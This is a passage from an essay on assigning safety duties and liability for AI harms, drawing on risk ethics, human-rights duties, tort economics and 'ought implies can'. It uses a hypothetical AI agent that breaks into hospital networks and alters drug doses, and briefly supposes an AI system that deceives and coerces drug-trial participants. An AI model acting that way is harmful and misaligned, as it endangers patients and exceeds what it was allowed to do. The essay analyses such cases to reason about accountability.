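The fourth rule accounts for people who live near a factory whose product they never use, but who use the product of a distant factory that puts its own neighbours at risk. The fifth also requires that everyone get a fair share of the advantages.

Under the fifth rule, a developer would have to justify exposing each patient to its AI agent, and could not just point to the agent's value to the economy. The exchange might be fair to patients at a city hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier, but it might be unfair to patients at a rural hospital that can afford neither the AI nor updates to its software. In that case, the developer could reduce the risk or help pay for the updates.

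Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open what is equitable and whether the system in question is one AI product, the AI industry or modern technology as a whole. Almost anyone benefits from modern technology as a whole, so a developer would naturally choose that definition.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that risk can matter to a person who never comes to harm because it can reduce her autonomy, the ability to shape her own life by choosing among adequate options. A trap on a path leaves a walker with one less safe route even if she never takes that path. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains that some risks similarly leave people with too few safe options. Oberdiek doesn't think that every risk does this. A trap in a remote forest doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who spends her life in a city. Making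 toast carries a small risk of fire, but it leaves the neighbours with as many safe options as before.

A patient who needs an operation has fewer safe places to have it if every hospital nearby runs the vulnerable software. On Oberdiek's account, that could wrong her before anyone breaks into the software. But an unconscious patient in an ambulance can't choose a hospital anyway, and her claim to be safe there is surely as strong as anyone's. In a review of Oberdiek's argument for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Sebok also doubts that risks limit people's options more than metaphorically. A trap physically closes a path, but people can still do everything they did before if nobody knows about the risk.

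Oberdiek judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would use. This standard is helpful for a safety duty because a reasonable person about to release an AI agent would want to see test results. A developer that ran no tests could not defend itself by saying it had no evidence of danger.

### Consent

If people have a right not to be put at risk, a natural way to make the risk acceptable is to ask for their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. The passenger declines.

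Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, when the company was about to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe, and the stakes were vastly larger. The driver had also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked very few of the world's eight billion people, if any. Häggström thinks each of these differences gave Altman a stronger reason for restraint. He seems right about Altman not having asked people, but the argument from the stakes is less obvious, since a useful AI model could also do far more good than saving five minutes.

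A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. If the same rule applied to technology, any one of eight billion people could stop a project. Hansson makes the same point about ordinary life, where one neighbour could forbid another to drive, the second could forbid the first to heat the house with coal, and so on until everyone had blocked everyone else. Asking what people *would* agree to is no easier, according to Hansson, because cautious and adventurous people would agree to different things.

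Häggström concludes that individual consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale and that AI companies need democratic consent instead. By this he means elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

Democratic consent would avoid the veto, but it isn't the same as each patient's consent. A majority can vote to put a minority at risk, which rights are partly meant to prevent. The voters may also not be the people at risk. American voters could approve an AI agent that breaks into hospitals in Kenya, whose patients had no vote. Hansson's requirement that people exposed to a risk get a fair share of the benefits would still matter after a vote.

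Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that an AI model kills everyone:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

That is a high expected death toll for one product. Häggström takes the figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists disagree about whether such calculations are a sound guide to action.

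The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is willing to accept a much larger risk. His "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction that he would accept in exchange for continued AI development, is 2%. He thinks that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

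0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49,

so extinction would be slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%.

The releases may not be independent. If the danger came from a flaw that all the models might share, surviving the first 10 releases would be some evidence that the flaw was absent or harmless, and the total risk would be lower than calculated here. But later models are more capable, so their risks may be higher. In either case, a company that asked for consent to one release at a time would conceal the total risk, which matters most to the people exposed.

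### O'Neill's objection

If the patients do have a right to be protected from dangerous AI agents, they still need to know who must protect them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that talk of rights tends to fail to settle this. In *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions*, O'Neill (2020) points out that a right to food or health care doesn't specify who must provide what for whom. The right is incomplete until institutions assign the duties to particular bearers, preferably competent ones. The rights of people whom nobody can yet identify, such as future generations, are "doubly" indeterminate because the right-holders are unknown as well. This applies to the patients too, since nobody knows who will be on the wards when the AI agent breaks in.

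An earlier essay by O'Neill, *Global justice: whose obligations?* (2004), argues that taking rights seriously requires matching them with duties that the duty-bearers can carry out. Assuming that states or "the international community" will secure a right is not enough if they lack the power to do so. O'Neill therefore prefers to start from duties rather than rights. This approach also includes duties that nobody can claim as a right, such as a duty to be generous, which might best describe what the bank with good security engineers owes the hospitals.

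The objection is much weaker against the duty not to deprive. All developers can simultaneously meet their duty not to attack the hospitals. But protection costs money, and no single firm can provide it to everyone.

Shue's account suggests that if uncertainty about who must provide protection defeated a right to food, it would also defeat the right to physical security, which depends on someone providing police. Few people would give up that right. For Shue, the duty to protect includes building institutions, so the lack of an institution is a reason to create one. O'Neill could accept most of this and still say that until the institution exists, a patient has nobody in particular to complain to.

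In *Poverty and rights*, Nickel defends modest rights to subsistence, basic health care and basic education. Nickel argues that these rights are feasible worldwide and don't place excessive burdens on those who must fulfil them, and that severe poverty creates high-priority duties for many parties at once. But this view still needs a way to divide those duties among the parties.

Collins concedes more to O'Neill in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*. For a human right to be claimable, Collins requires that

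1. particular agents owe its content to each person and wrong anyone who doesn't receive it,
2. they owe it whether or not any specific institution exists, and
3. the right-holder may use threats or force, within limits, to obtain it.

No agent can supply food or medical care to every human being. Agents have duties only to do what they can, so nobody owes these goods to everyone, and there is no human right to them in this sense. Collins also rejects the idea that humanity as a whole owes them, because humanity has no way of making decisions and blaming it for a failure would also mean blaming people who had done their share.

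On Collins's view, everyone can claim fair consideration. Each agent must think reasonably about how it could help to secure a good, treat no one's claim unfairly in doing so, and then act on its conclusion. It should choose the best option that it reasonably believes would help and would not be wrong. If several are equally good, it should pick at random, so that it can't simply help whomever it likes.

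In the hospital case, this view would give each cloud provider and each bank a definite duty even before a government assigned one. A provider that could help only 50 of 1,000 equally needy hospitals might have to choose them by lot. The other 950 would still have their old software, but the provider would owe them nothing more. Collins admits it would be nice to be able to demand more.

For AI safety, a government can drop the second of Collins's conditions. It can pass a law that names the developer, the regulator and the hospital's supplier and says what each must do. O'Neill's objection is then a good reason to write the law carefully, but it doesn't cast doubt on the patients' rights.

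### States first, or everyone directly

Human-rights theorists disagree about who owes what before such a law exists. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set out the two main positions in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They discuss claims to benefit from technology, but the same positions can also apply to claims to be protected from it.

On the institutionalist view, duties fall first on states, which have strict duties to the people within their borders. If a state can't or won't carry them out, "waves of duty" spread outwards to richer countries or to whoever else has the capacity. On the interactionist view, human-rights duties bind everyone from the start, but the duties to help are "imperfect", which means they are strict but leave the bearer some choice about how to meet them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that each party should aim to do its fair share, and may have to do more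 if others are doing too little.

Suppose the hospitals are in a country with no AI law. An institutionalist would say that the government is failing and would look for whoever is most able to step in, perhaps a foreign government or a large cloud provider. An interactionist would say that the developer already owes the patients protection and must not wait for a regulator to require it. The institutionalist view gives the patients one obvious place to complain, but it depends on somebody noticing that the state has failed. The interactionist view avoids that delay but again raises O'Neill's question about who must do what.

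The disagreement matters less for the duty not to deprive, because a developer doesn't need a government to tell it that its product shouldn't hack into hospitals.

### What human-rights law requires

The law is closer to the institutionalist view. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states under international law to regulate AI. That right appears in several treaties and in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The right forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats by others.

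Courts have interpreted this protective duty broadly. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster, so the threat needn't come from a human being. The Inter-American Court has held that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause environmental damage in other countries. Druzin and colleagues argue that, by the same reasoning, a country where developers train AI models could have duties to people abroad.

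These duties are harder to establish when the threat is uncertain. In a case about policing, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to particular people's lives. The risk of human extinction from AI would probably fail that test. The UN Human Rights Committee has since used a wider test, "reasonably foreseeable threats", and has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. For environmental harm, it has also endorsed a precautionary approach, under which states should act against grave threats before the science is certain. Druzin and colleagues extend this approach to AI. Their critics reply that AI's benefits are certain, while the danger of extinction is speculative.

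The argument is easier to make for the hospital case. After the incidents of 2026, break-ins to outside systems by AI agents are reasonably foreseeable in any ordinary sense. A government that knew that 1,000 hospitals were vulnerable and that a particular AI agent was attacking similar networks might fail even the stricter policing test.

Human-rights law places no such obligation directly on private developers, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) say that companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, and should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their operations. The developer whose AI agent breaks into the hospitals probably causes the harm, and a deployer that gave the agent careless permissions contributes to it. A cloud provider that rented out computing power in the ordinary way might only be linked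 to the harm, though that could change if it knew what the agent was doing.

The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, so companies can decide how far to follow them, as Druzin and colleagues point out. The patients would have a legal claim against the developer only if their government, or the developer's, had created one.

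## Duties for whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost

Many economists, and the lawyers they have influenced, would assign a safety duty to whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, without first settling who created the risk or whose rights it threatens. In the hospital case, that could be the developer, the cloud provider or the hospitals themselves.

### Coase, Calabresi and Hand

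In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) called problems such as factory smoke drifting over neighbouring houses "reciprocal", because protecting the neighbours would harm the factory's owner. He thought it was a mistake to see only the harm to the neighbours and ask how to restrain the factory, as most people would. In another of his cases, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machines would mean more doctoring but fewer sweets. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whichever side suffers it.

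Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would settle on the cheapest solution wherever the law placed the loss. If the hospitals bore the cost of break-ins that the developer could easily prevent, they would pay the developer to prevent them. In practice, 1,000 hospitals can't easily negotiate with a developer they may never have heard of, and each would rather the others paid.

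The legal scholar Guido Calabresi studied cases like this, where bargaining fails. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply.

An American judge, Learned Hand, had already given courts a formula for deciding when somebody should have taken a precaution. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. A tug's crew had set it adrift, but the man employed to look after the barge had gone ashore. Hand's test was whether

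B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Hand applied it to the barge's owner, who was one of the victims, and decided that the owner should have had somebody on board.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents.

### A worked example

Suppose a break-in at the hospitals would cause $100 million in losses and has a 10% chance of happening. The expected loss is then $10 million. The table shows three possible precautions, each taken alone.

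| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in afterwards | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and retrains the AI agent | $3 million | 2% | $8 million | $5 million |
| The cloud provider checks what its customers run, removing 30% of the risk | $1 million | 7% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 1,000 hospitals update their software for $20,000 each | $20 million | 1% | $9 million | −$11 million |

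The hospitals could reduce the risk most, but the updates would cost twice the entire expected loss. The cloud provider would spend the least and prevent slightly more harm per dollar than the developer. But the developer is the least-cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, because the precaution and the remaining risk together cost $5 million if it acts, compared with $8 million if only the cloud provider acts.

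The developer and the cloud provider both pass Hand's test when considered separately. Once the developer has acted, though, the cloud provider's check would remove 30% of a 2% risk:

30% × 2% × $100 million = $600,000

The check costs $1 million but would now prevent only $600,000 of expected losses, so it is no longer worth doing. A court that looked at each firm alone might require both precautions and waste $400,000. If the possible loss were $1 billion, the same check would prevent $6 million of expected losses and be well worth adding.

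Now suppose a software supplier releases an easier update that costs each hospital $2,000. The hospitals would spend $2 million to prevent $9 million of expected losses, a net gain of $7 million. This makes them the least-cost avoider, so the duty moves to them. The same is true at any price below $4,000 per hospital, even though the developer and its AI agent have not changed.

Courts and regulators would rarely have such precise figures. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that a court could instead place the loss on whoever was best able to compare the costs and act on the result. For a new AI model, that would often be the developer, since it can run tests that no hospital could.

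### The objection from rights

On this account, who created the risk matters only as a clue to who can reduce it cheaply. If updates cost $2,000, a developer could release an AI agent that it knew attacked networks, and the hospitals would have to pay to protect themselves from it. On a rights-based account, the developer still owes the patients a duty not to endanger them, just as people keep their right against burglars when locks become cheap.

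An economist can reply that one party can take the precaution while another pays for it. Collins makes a similar distinction between the doctors who treat climate refugees and the taxpayers who should bear the cost. The hospitals could install the updates and send the developer the $2 million bill. The developer would pay $1 million less than if it ran its own tests, and the chance of a break-in would be 1% instead of 2%, so concern for the patients seems to favor this arrangement.

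This reply works if somebody makes the developer pay. But a regulator could order the updates immediately, while the hospitals waited years for a legislature to arrange the compensation. Money also can't compensate a patient who dies because of a break-in that the updates failed to prevent. Calabresi himself held that accident law had to achieve justice as well as keep costs low.

Governments could compensate victims directly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public scheme covering injuries caused by AI, especially if AI also puts many people out of work. But Ramakrishnan considers this a radical reform that legislatures should take up along with wider economic changes, and doubts that it should cover only injuries from AI.

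### Negligence or strict liability

Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, is an indirect way to make companies take precautions. Under a negligence rule, unlike under strict liability, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care.

In the example with $20,000 updates, the developer would spend $3 million on testing under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it would then not be liable for the remaining $2 million of expected losses, and the hospitals would bear them. Under strict liability, the developer would bear those losses too, for a total of $5 million, which is still less than the $10 million it would expect to pay if it did nothing.

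The choice of rule matters more when an AI model also benefits people who don't pay for it. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model caused but would receive only part of the benefit. For example, most users who ask what dose of a common medicine is safe benefit from a clear answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. If the developer had to pay whenever that happened, it would probably make the model refuse far too often.

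The defence is qualified because victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone, such as the hospital break-in or another act by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and that the standard remedy is to make them bear it. Dissatisfied customers can influence a developer by buying from a competitor, but outsiders like the hospitals have no such influence, as Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability*.

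Weil also thinks that courts examine negligence too narrowly. If somebody driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Strict liability would give the company a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet.

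Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find an activity too dangerous to carry on at all. In a 1951 English case, a judge said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they shouldn't play there. Following common practice isn't always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. These cases show that courts can ask Weil's broader questions, but they are weaker evidence that courts will ask them about a new kind of AI model.

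Weil would reward the wider benefits of AI with subsidies, so that developers could still pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't give a developer any reason to let its model answer the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would, and a government would need great expertise to run one. This objection seems right for information that can be used well or badly. It matters much less in the hospital case, since few people benefit from an AI agent that breaks into hospitals. Given Ramakrishnan's rule on malfunctions, the developer would probably pay in that case under either system.

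### Losses too large to pay

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. If it is liable for any disaster but can lose no more than its assets, the expected losses are as follows.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected loss to everyone | Developer's own expected loss |
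|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, at a total cost of $400 million. But under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones, which would cost it only $60 million, including its own expected loss.

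Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better here because enough care can free the developer from all liability. On these figures, whether it does work better depends on which measures a court would accept as reasonable care. If the advanced measures were enough, the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing more, which is cheaper than the $60 million alternative. If only the comprehensive measures were enough, the developer would do better to take the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

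Ramakrishnan accepts that losses of this size are a serious problem under either rule. Liability could make matters worse after a first disaster. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little to lose, so it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Weil's solution is to charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

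0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would award each victim an extra $20 million, so that the developer and deployer pay for the catastrophe they risked. They would have to pay while they were still solvent and courts were still working.

However, they would pay only if the trial went wrong. If the chance of that was one in 10, their expected payment was only $200 million, a tenth of the risk they had imposed. Multiplying the award by 10 would correct this but could bankrupt them, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. Weil acknowledges that the method works badly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a smaller accident first.

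Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer would have to judge a model's risk before its release. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) see some promise in this, but warn that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to insure catastrophic AI risks.

### Discouraging developers from looking

Ramakrishnan's most worrying argument is that liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Suppose the developer in the hospital case runs tests and sees its AI agent attack other networks. If it releases the agent anyway, the victims' lawyers can use the test records to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and a court may award punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that never ran the tests would have no such records.

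Replacing negligence with strict liability would still leave developers with a reason to avoid collecting evidence, because victims would still have to prove which model had harmed them. For example, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it instead lets anyone download the model, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has to worry that a court will find the riskier kind of release careless.

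Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records reduce a responsible company's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers supported this view. But nuclear operators already answer to inspectors who expect thorough records. A frontier developer has much more freedom to decide what to investigate, although some American states now require it to publish a safety framework. Records also help a company most if it found little danger or fixed what it found. A company that found a serious danger and wants to release the model anyway has much less reason to want them.

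The cost-based account is also harder to apply if developers don't investigate the risks. Filling in the table for the hospital case required knowing that the chance of a break-in was 10% and that testing would reduce it to 2%, and often only the developer can find this out. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is harmed, and should give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do.

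## What "ought implies can" requires

A law that requires developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models will protect people only if the developers are able to do so. Many philosophers also think that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to do it, a principle known as "ought implies can". People usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, but van Berkel and Lyon, in the 2020 conference paper *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, trace it to Aristotle and to a maxim of Roman law that there is no obligation to do the impossible. O'Neill applies it to world hunger. In a passage that Buckwalter quotes in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, O'Neill argues that institutions cannot have obligations to perform tasks they are incapable of, just as nobody has an obligation "to grow wings and fly".

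The principle is mostly used to show that somebody does *not* have a duty. The rural hospital with one technician could argue like this:

1. An actor has a duty to ensure an outcome only if it can ensure that outcome.
2. The hospital can't ensure that AI agents stay out of its network.
3. The hospital therefore has no duty to ensure this.

The second premise is fairly easy to defend because "ensure" sets such a high standard. A hospital that updated its software in the earlier cost example would not have ensured anything, but it would have removed most of the risk. Under the argument, the hospital has no duty to guarantee the outcome, but it might still have a duty to install the update.

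Ability also changes over time, so the philosopher Yishai Cohen includes a time in the principle: if an agent ought to do something at a given time, it can do it at that time. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, gives the example of an accountant responsible for getting a company's tax return filed by 5 p.m. At 4:55 the company's network crashes, and the accountant can no longer get the return filed in time. If the principle is true, the accountant had the duty all day until it lapsed at 4:55. The accountant also didn't need to file the return personally, because an assistant could do it. Similarly, a hospital with no security skills may be able to protect its network by hiring someone who has them.

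### Senses of "can"

The first premise of the hospital's argument is more or less plausible depending on what "can" means.

| Sense of "can" | How it might be missing at the rural hospital |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | One regulator orders the hospital to keep its records system running all night, and another orders it to shut the system down |
| Physical possibility | The technician would have to read thousands of log entries a second |
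| Skill | The technician has never repaired a network under attack |
| Opportunity | The technician has the skill but is on a plane when the attack begins |
| Knowledge of how | One command would shut the AI agent out, but the technician doesn't know what it is |
| Bearable cost | The hospital could disconnect from the internet, but it would have to turn patients away |

*Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* reproduces the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's "moderate" version of the principle, which requires opportunity, physical and psychological ability, and some control over the result. Haji adds that ability may also require know-how.

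Van Ackeren and Kühler (2015), in *Ethics on Edge?*, treat demandingness and inability as separate reasons why a moral claim might lapse. A hospital that says it can't disconnect from the internet usually means that disconnecting would be too disruptive. Whether that is a good reason depends on what is at stake. If an AI agent has started changing patients' drug doses, disconnecting may be bearable even if the hospital has to turn new patients away. Inability doesn't depend on the stakes, since a technician can't read thousands of log entries a second even in an emergency.

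The hospital's argument fails if it uses "can" in two different senses. Nearly everyone would accept the first premise if "can" means physical possibility. But if the second premise is true only when "can" means "can at a bearable cost", the conclusion doesn't follow.

Van Berkel and Lyon show how much depends on the choice. They set out ten versions of the principle in a logic of "seeing to it that" something happens. One of the weaker versions, in words, is:

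*If something ought to be the case for an agent, then it is possible for it to become the case.*

This doesn't require the agent to have any influence. A lunar eclipse is possible, but it would be absurd to give anyone a duty to bring one about. A stronger version requires ability:

*If something ought to be the case for an agent, then the agent has a choice available that guarantees it.*

In this logic, a choice guarantees an outcome only if the outcome follows no matter what other agents choose. The rural hospital's network could stay safe, because the developer might switch off its AI agent. So the possibility version doesn't rule out a duty on the hospital to keep the network safe, but the ability version does, because nothing the hospital can choose would guarantee the network's safety.

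Another version requires control, meaning that the agent must also be able to guarantee the opposite outcome. On this version, if a supplier will update a hospital's software tonight whatever the hospital does, the hospital has no duty concerning that update. On yet another version, an agent that ought to do something *ought to be able* to do it. A hospital that can't protect its patients may then still have a duty to protect them, and it ought to have the means as well.

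Van Berkel and Lyon prove that anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the possibility version. That person need not accept the version about what an agent ought to be able to do. Van Berkel and Lyon think philosophers have made good cases for each of the ten versions, and don't choose among them.

### The case for the principle

One argument for the principle is that duties should guide action. An agent can only choose among the things it can do, so a duty to do something else doesn't help it decide. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) make a similar point about obligations as constraints on action. They think it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to stay in force when nobody could act on it.

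A second argument is that it is unfair to blame the helpless. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, find this reasoning in several philosophers and set out its assumptions:

1. Agents don't deserve blame for failing to do what they cannot do.
2. Agents ought to do only what they would deserve blame for failing to do.
3. Agents therefore ought to do only what they can do.

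The second assumption is doubtful, because someone can have an excuse for failing to fulfil a duty. A developer that relied on a faulty testing tool might not deserve blame for releasing a dangerous AI agent, but may still have had a duty not to release it.

Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, asks whether demanding what someone cannot do is a conceptual mistake or merely unfair. If it is a conceptual mistake, there can be no exceptions, but if it is merely unfair, there might be one for an actor that made itself unable to comply, since that actor has less reason to complain.

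### Sinnott-Armstrong and Graham

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" only *suggests* "can" in conversation. Similarly, someone who says that some of the safety tests went well suggests that others did not, but could add "in fact, they all did" without contradiction. People often use "ought" to give advice, and because advising the impossible is pointless, listeners assume that the advice is possible to follow. They need not assume this when "ought" expresses a complaint. "He ought to be here by now" makes sense even if the man is stuck in another city. Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledged in The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) that many people find this view unfair, but added, "I think that's the way morality is."

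In *‘Ought Implies Can’*, King replies that the link between "ought" and "can" fails the usual tests for a conversational suggestion. Speakers should be able to cancel such a suggestion, and listeners should be able to work it out from the general rules of conversation. King also rejects the view that "ought" presupposes "can". Presuppositions usually survive negation: "She hasn't stopped smoking" still implies that she used to smoke. But "It isn't true that she ought to save him, because she can't" makes sense, which it wouldn't if "ought" presupposed "can".

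Peter Graham, another sceptic cited by Henne and colleagues, argues from cases in which a person can't help doing something terrible. Suppose a surgeon with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill a healthy patient and use the patient's organs to save five others. A bystander may surely use force to stop the surgeon, even though the five will then die. The natural explanation is that the surgeon is acting wrongly, and so ought to stop even though he can't.

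This argument is weaker than it looks, because the patient's right not to be killed could alone justify the force. People may shut down an AI agent that is attacking a hospital even if they don't believe the agent has neglected a duty.

Bradley suggests in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that defenders and critics of the principle are both partly right. If the meaning of "ought" varies with context, the principle can be true when people are deciding what to do and false in many other conversations.

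### What people say about impossible duties

If "ought" implies "can" because of what the words mean, people who understand them should deny that someone ought to do something they know he can't do. Several research teams have tested this prediction.

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport but can't, because of either a car accident or depression. They chose among four statements about whether Walter was obligated and whether he was able. Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose the statement that he was obligated but not physically able. Buckwalter and Turri later asked one group about obligation and another about blame. In the obligation group, 85% said Walter was obligated but unable, and in the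 blame group, 97% said he was unable and not to blame.

Kurthy and colleagues suspected that people who chose "obligated, but not able" were only describing the story, in which Walter makes a promise and then has an accident. They repeated the accident version, and 88% again chose this answer. When another group saw the statements with "even if" and "because" in place of "but" and "and", only 5% said Walter was obligated even if he was unable. In a follow-up with the original wording, 23 of 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" explained that they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident.

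Kurthy and colleagues then retested four of the stories with clearer questions.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: does not have the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Walter can't collect Brown after a car accident | 80% | 99% |
| A playground safety worker with sudden paralysis can't remove broken glass | 88% or 98%, depending on the wording | 86% |
| A lifeguard can't reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 79% |
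| A bystander with sudden paralysis can't save a drowning girl | 88% | 73% |

Buckwalter replies that people also said the bystander ought to save the girl when his legs had been paralysed since birth, so they can't have been thinking of an earlier time when he was able. Kurthy and colleagues retested only the story with sudden paralysis. But if people firmly believed that someone can have a duty he is unable to fulfil, changing a few words shouldn't reverse the results.

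Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied why someone couldn't keep a promise. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves on time, but his car breaks down. In the other he decides that he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, too late to arrive by noon. Participants then rated the statement that, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed. In a second experiment, judgments about "ought" correlated with judgments about blame, but not significantly with judgments about ability.

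These results are a problem for philosophers who think the principle is true by definition. They do much less to weaken the argument that duties should guide action, because that argument doesn't depend on how most people use a word. Henne and colleagues also allow that a restricted principle may hold for first-person judgments about the present or the future. Safety duties are forward-looking, so the principle is better supported for them than for complaints about the past. However, Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, describes a common concern that the arguments for the principle may establish only a form too weak for the uses philosophers make of it.

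### When an actor made itself unable

Suppose a deployer dismisses the only employees who know how to shut down its AI agent, to save money. Three months later the agent attacks hospitals, and nobody at the company can stop it. If inability always cancels a duty, the deployer has no duty to stop the attack, even though it caused its own inability by dismissing those employees.

There are two ways to avoid this result. One is to say, as most participants said of Adams, that the deployer still ought to stop the attack in June even though it can't. The other is to accept that this duty lapsed in June but add that the deployer broke an earlier duty in March, when it could have kept the employees or trained replacements. The earlier duty is consistent with "ought implies can" because the deployer was able to fulfil it at the time.

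Both answers allow people to blame the deployer and make it pay for the damage. But the earlier duty is more useful for preventing harm, because it requires the deployer to act while the harm is still avoidable. A developer that can't recall copies of a downloadable model is in a similar position.

An earlier duty has to be reasonable too. The deployer could have foreseen that it might need to shut down its own agent, and it could have afforded to keep a few employees. The rural hospital may also have chosen not to hire a security team, but if it spent the money on nurses it could not do without, it did not make itself unable in the same sense. A wealthy hospital that ignored years of free updates has a much worse excuse.

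### Unwillingness presented as inability

People often say they can't do something when they are only unwilling to do it. The political philosopher David Estlund discusses a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Few people would think that this releases Bill from the duty to stop. Estlund proposes that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed provided she tried and didn't give up. Bill would succeed if he did this, so by this test he is able to stop.

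Estlund also distinguishes what is unlikely from what is impossible. A professor will almost certainly not dance like a chicken during a lecture, but could easily do so. Likewise, predicting that a company will never spend more on safety does not prove that it can't.

Estlund's test is harder to apply to organisations. Suppose a safety engineer wants to delay the release of the AI agent, but the executives refuse. She will fail however hard she tries, so she is unable to delay it. The company would succeed if its executives decided to delay it, so it is unwilling rather than unable. The engineer may have a duty to object or to refuse to sign off on the release, but the duty to delay it falls on the company.

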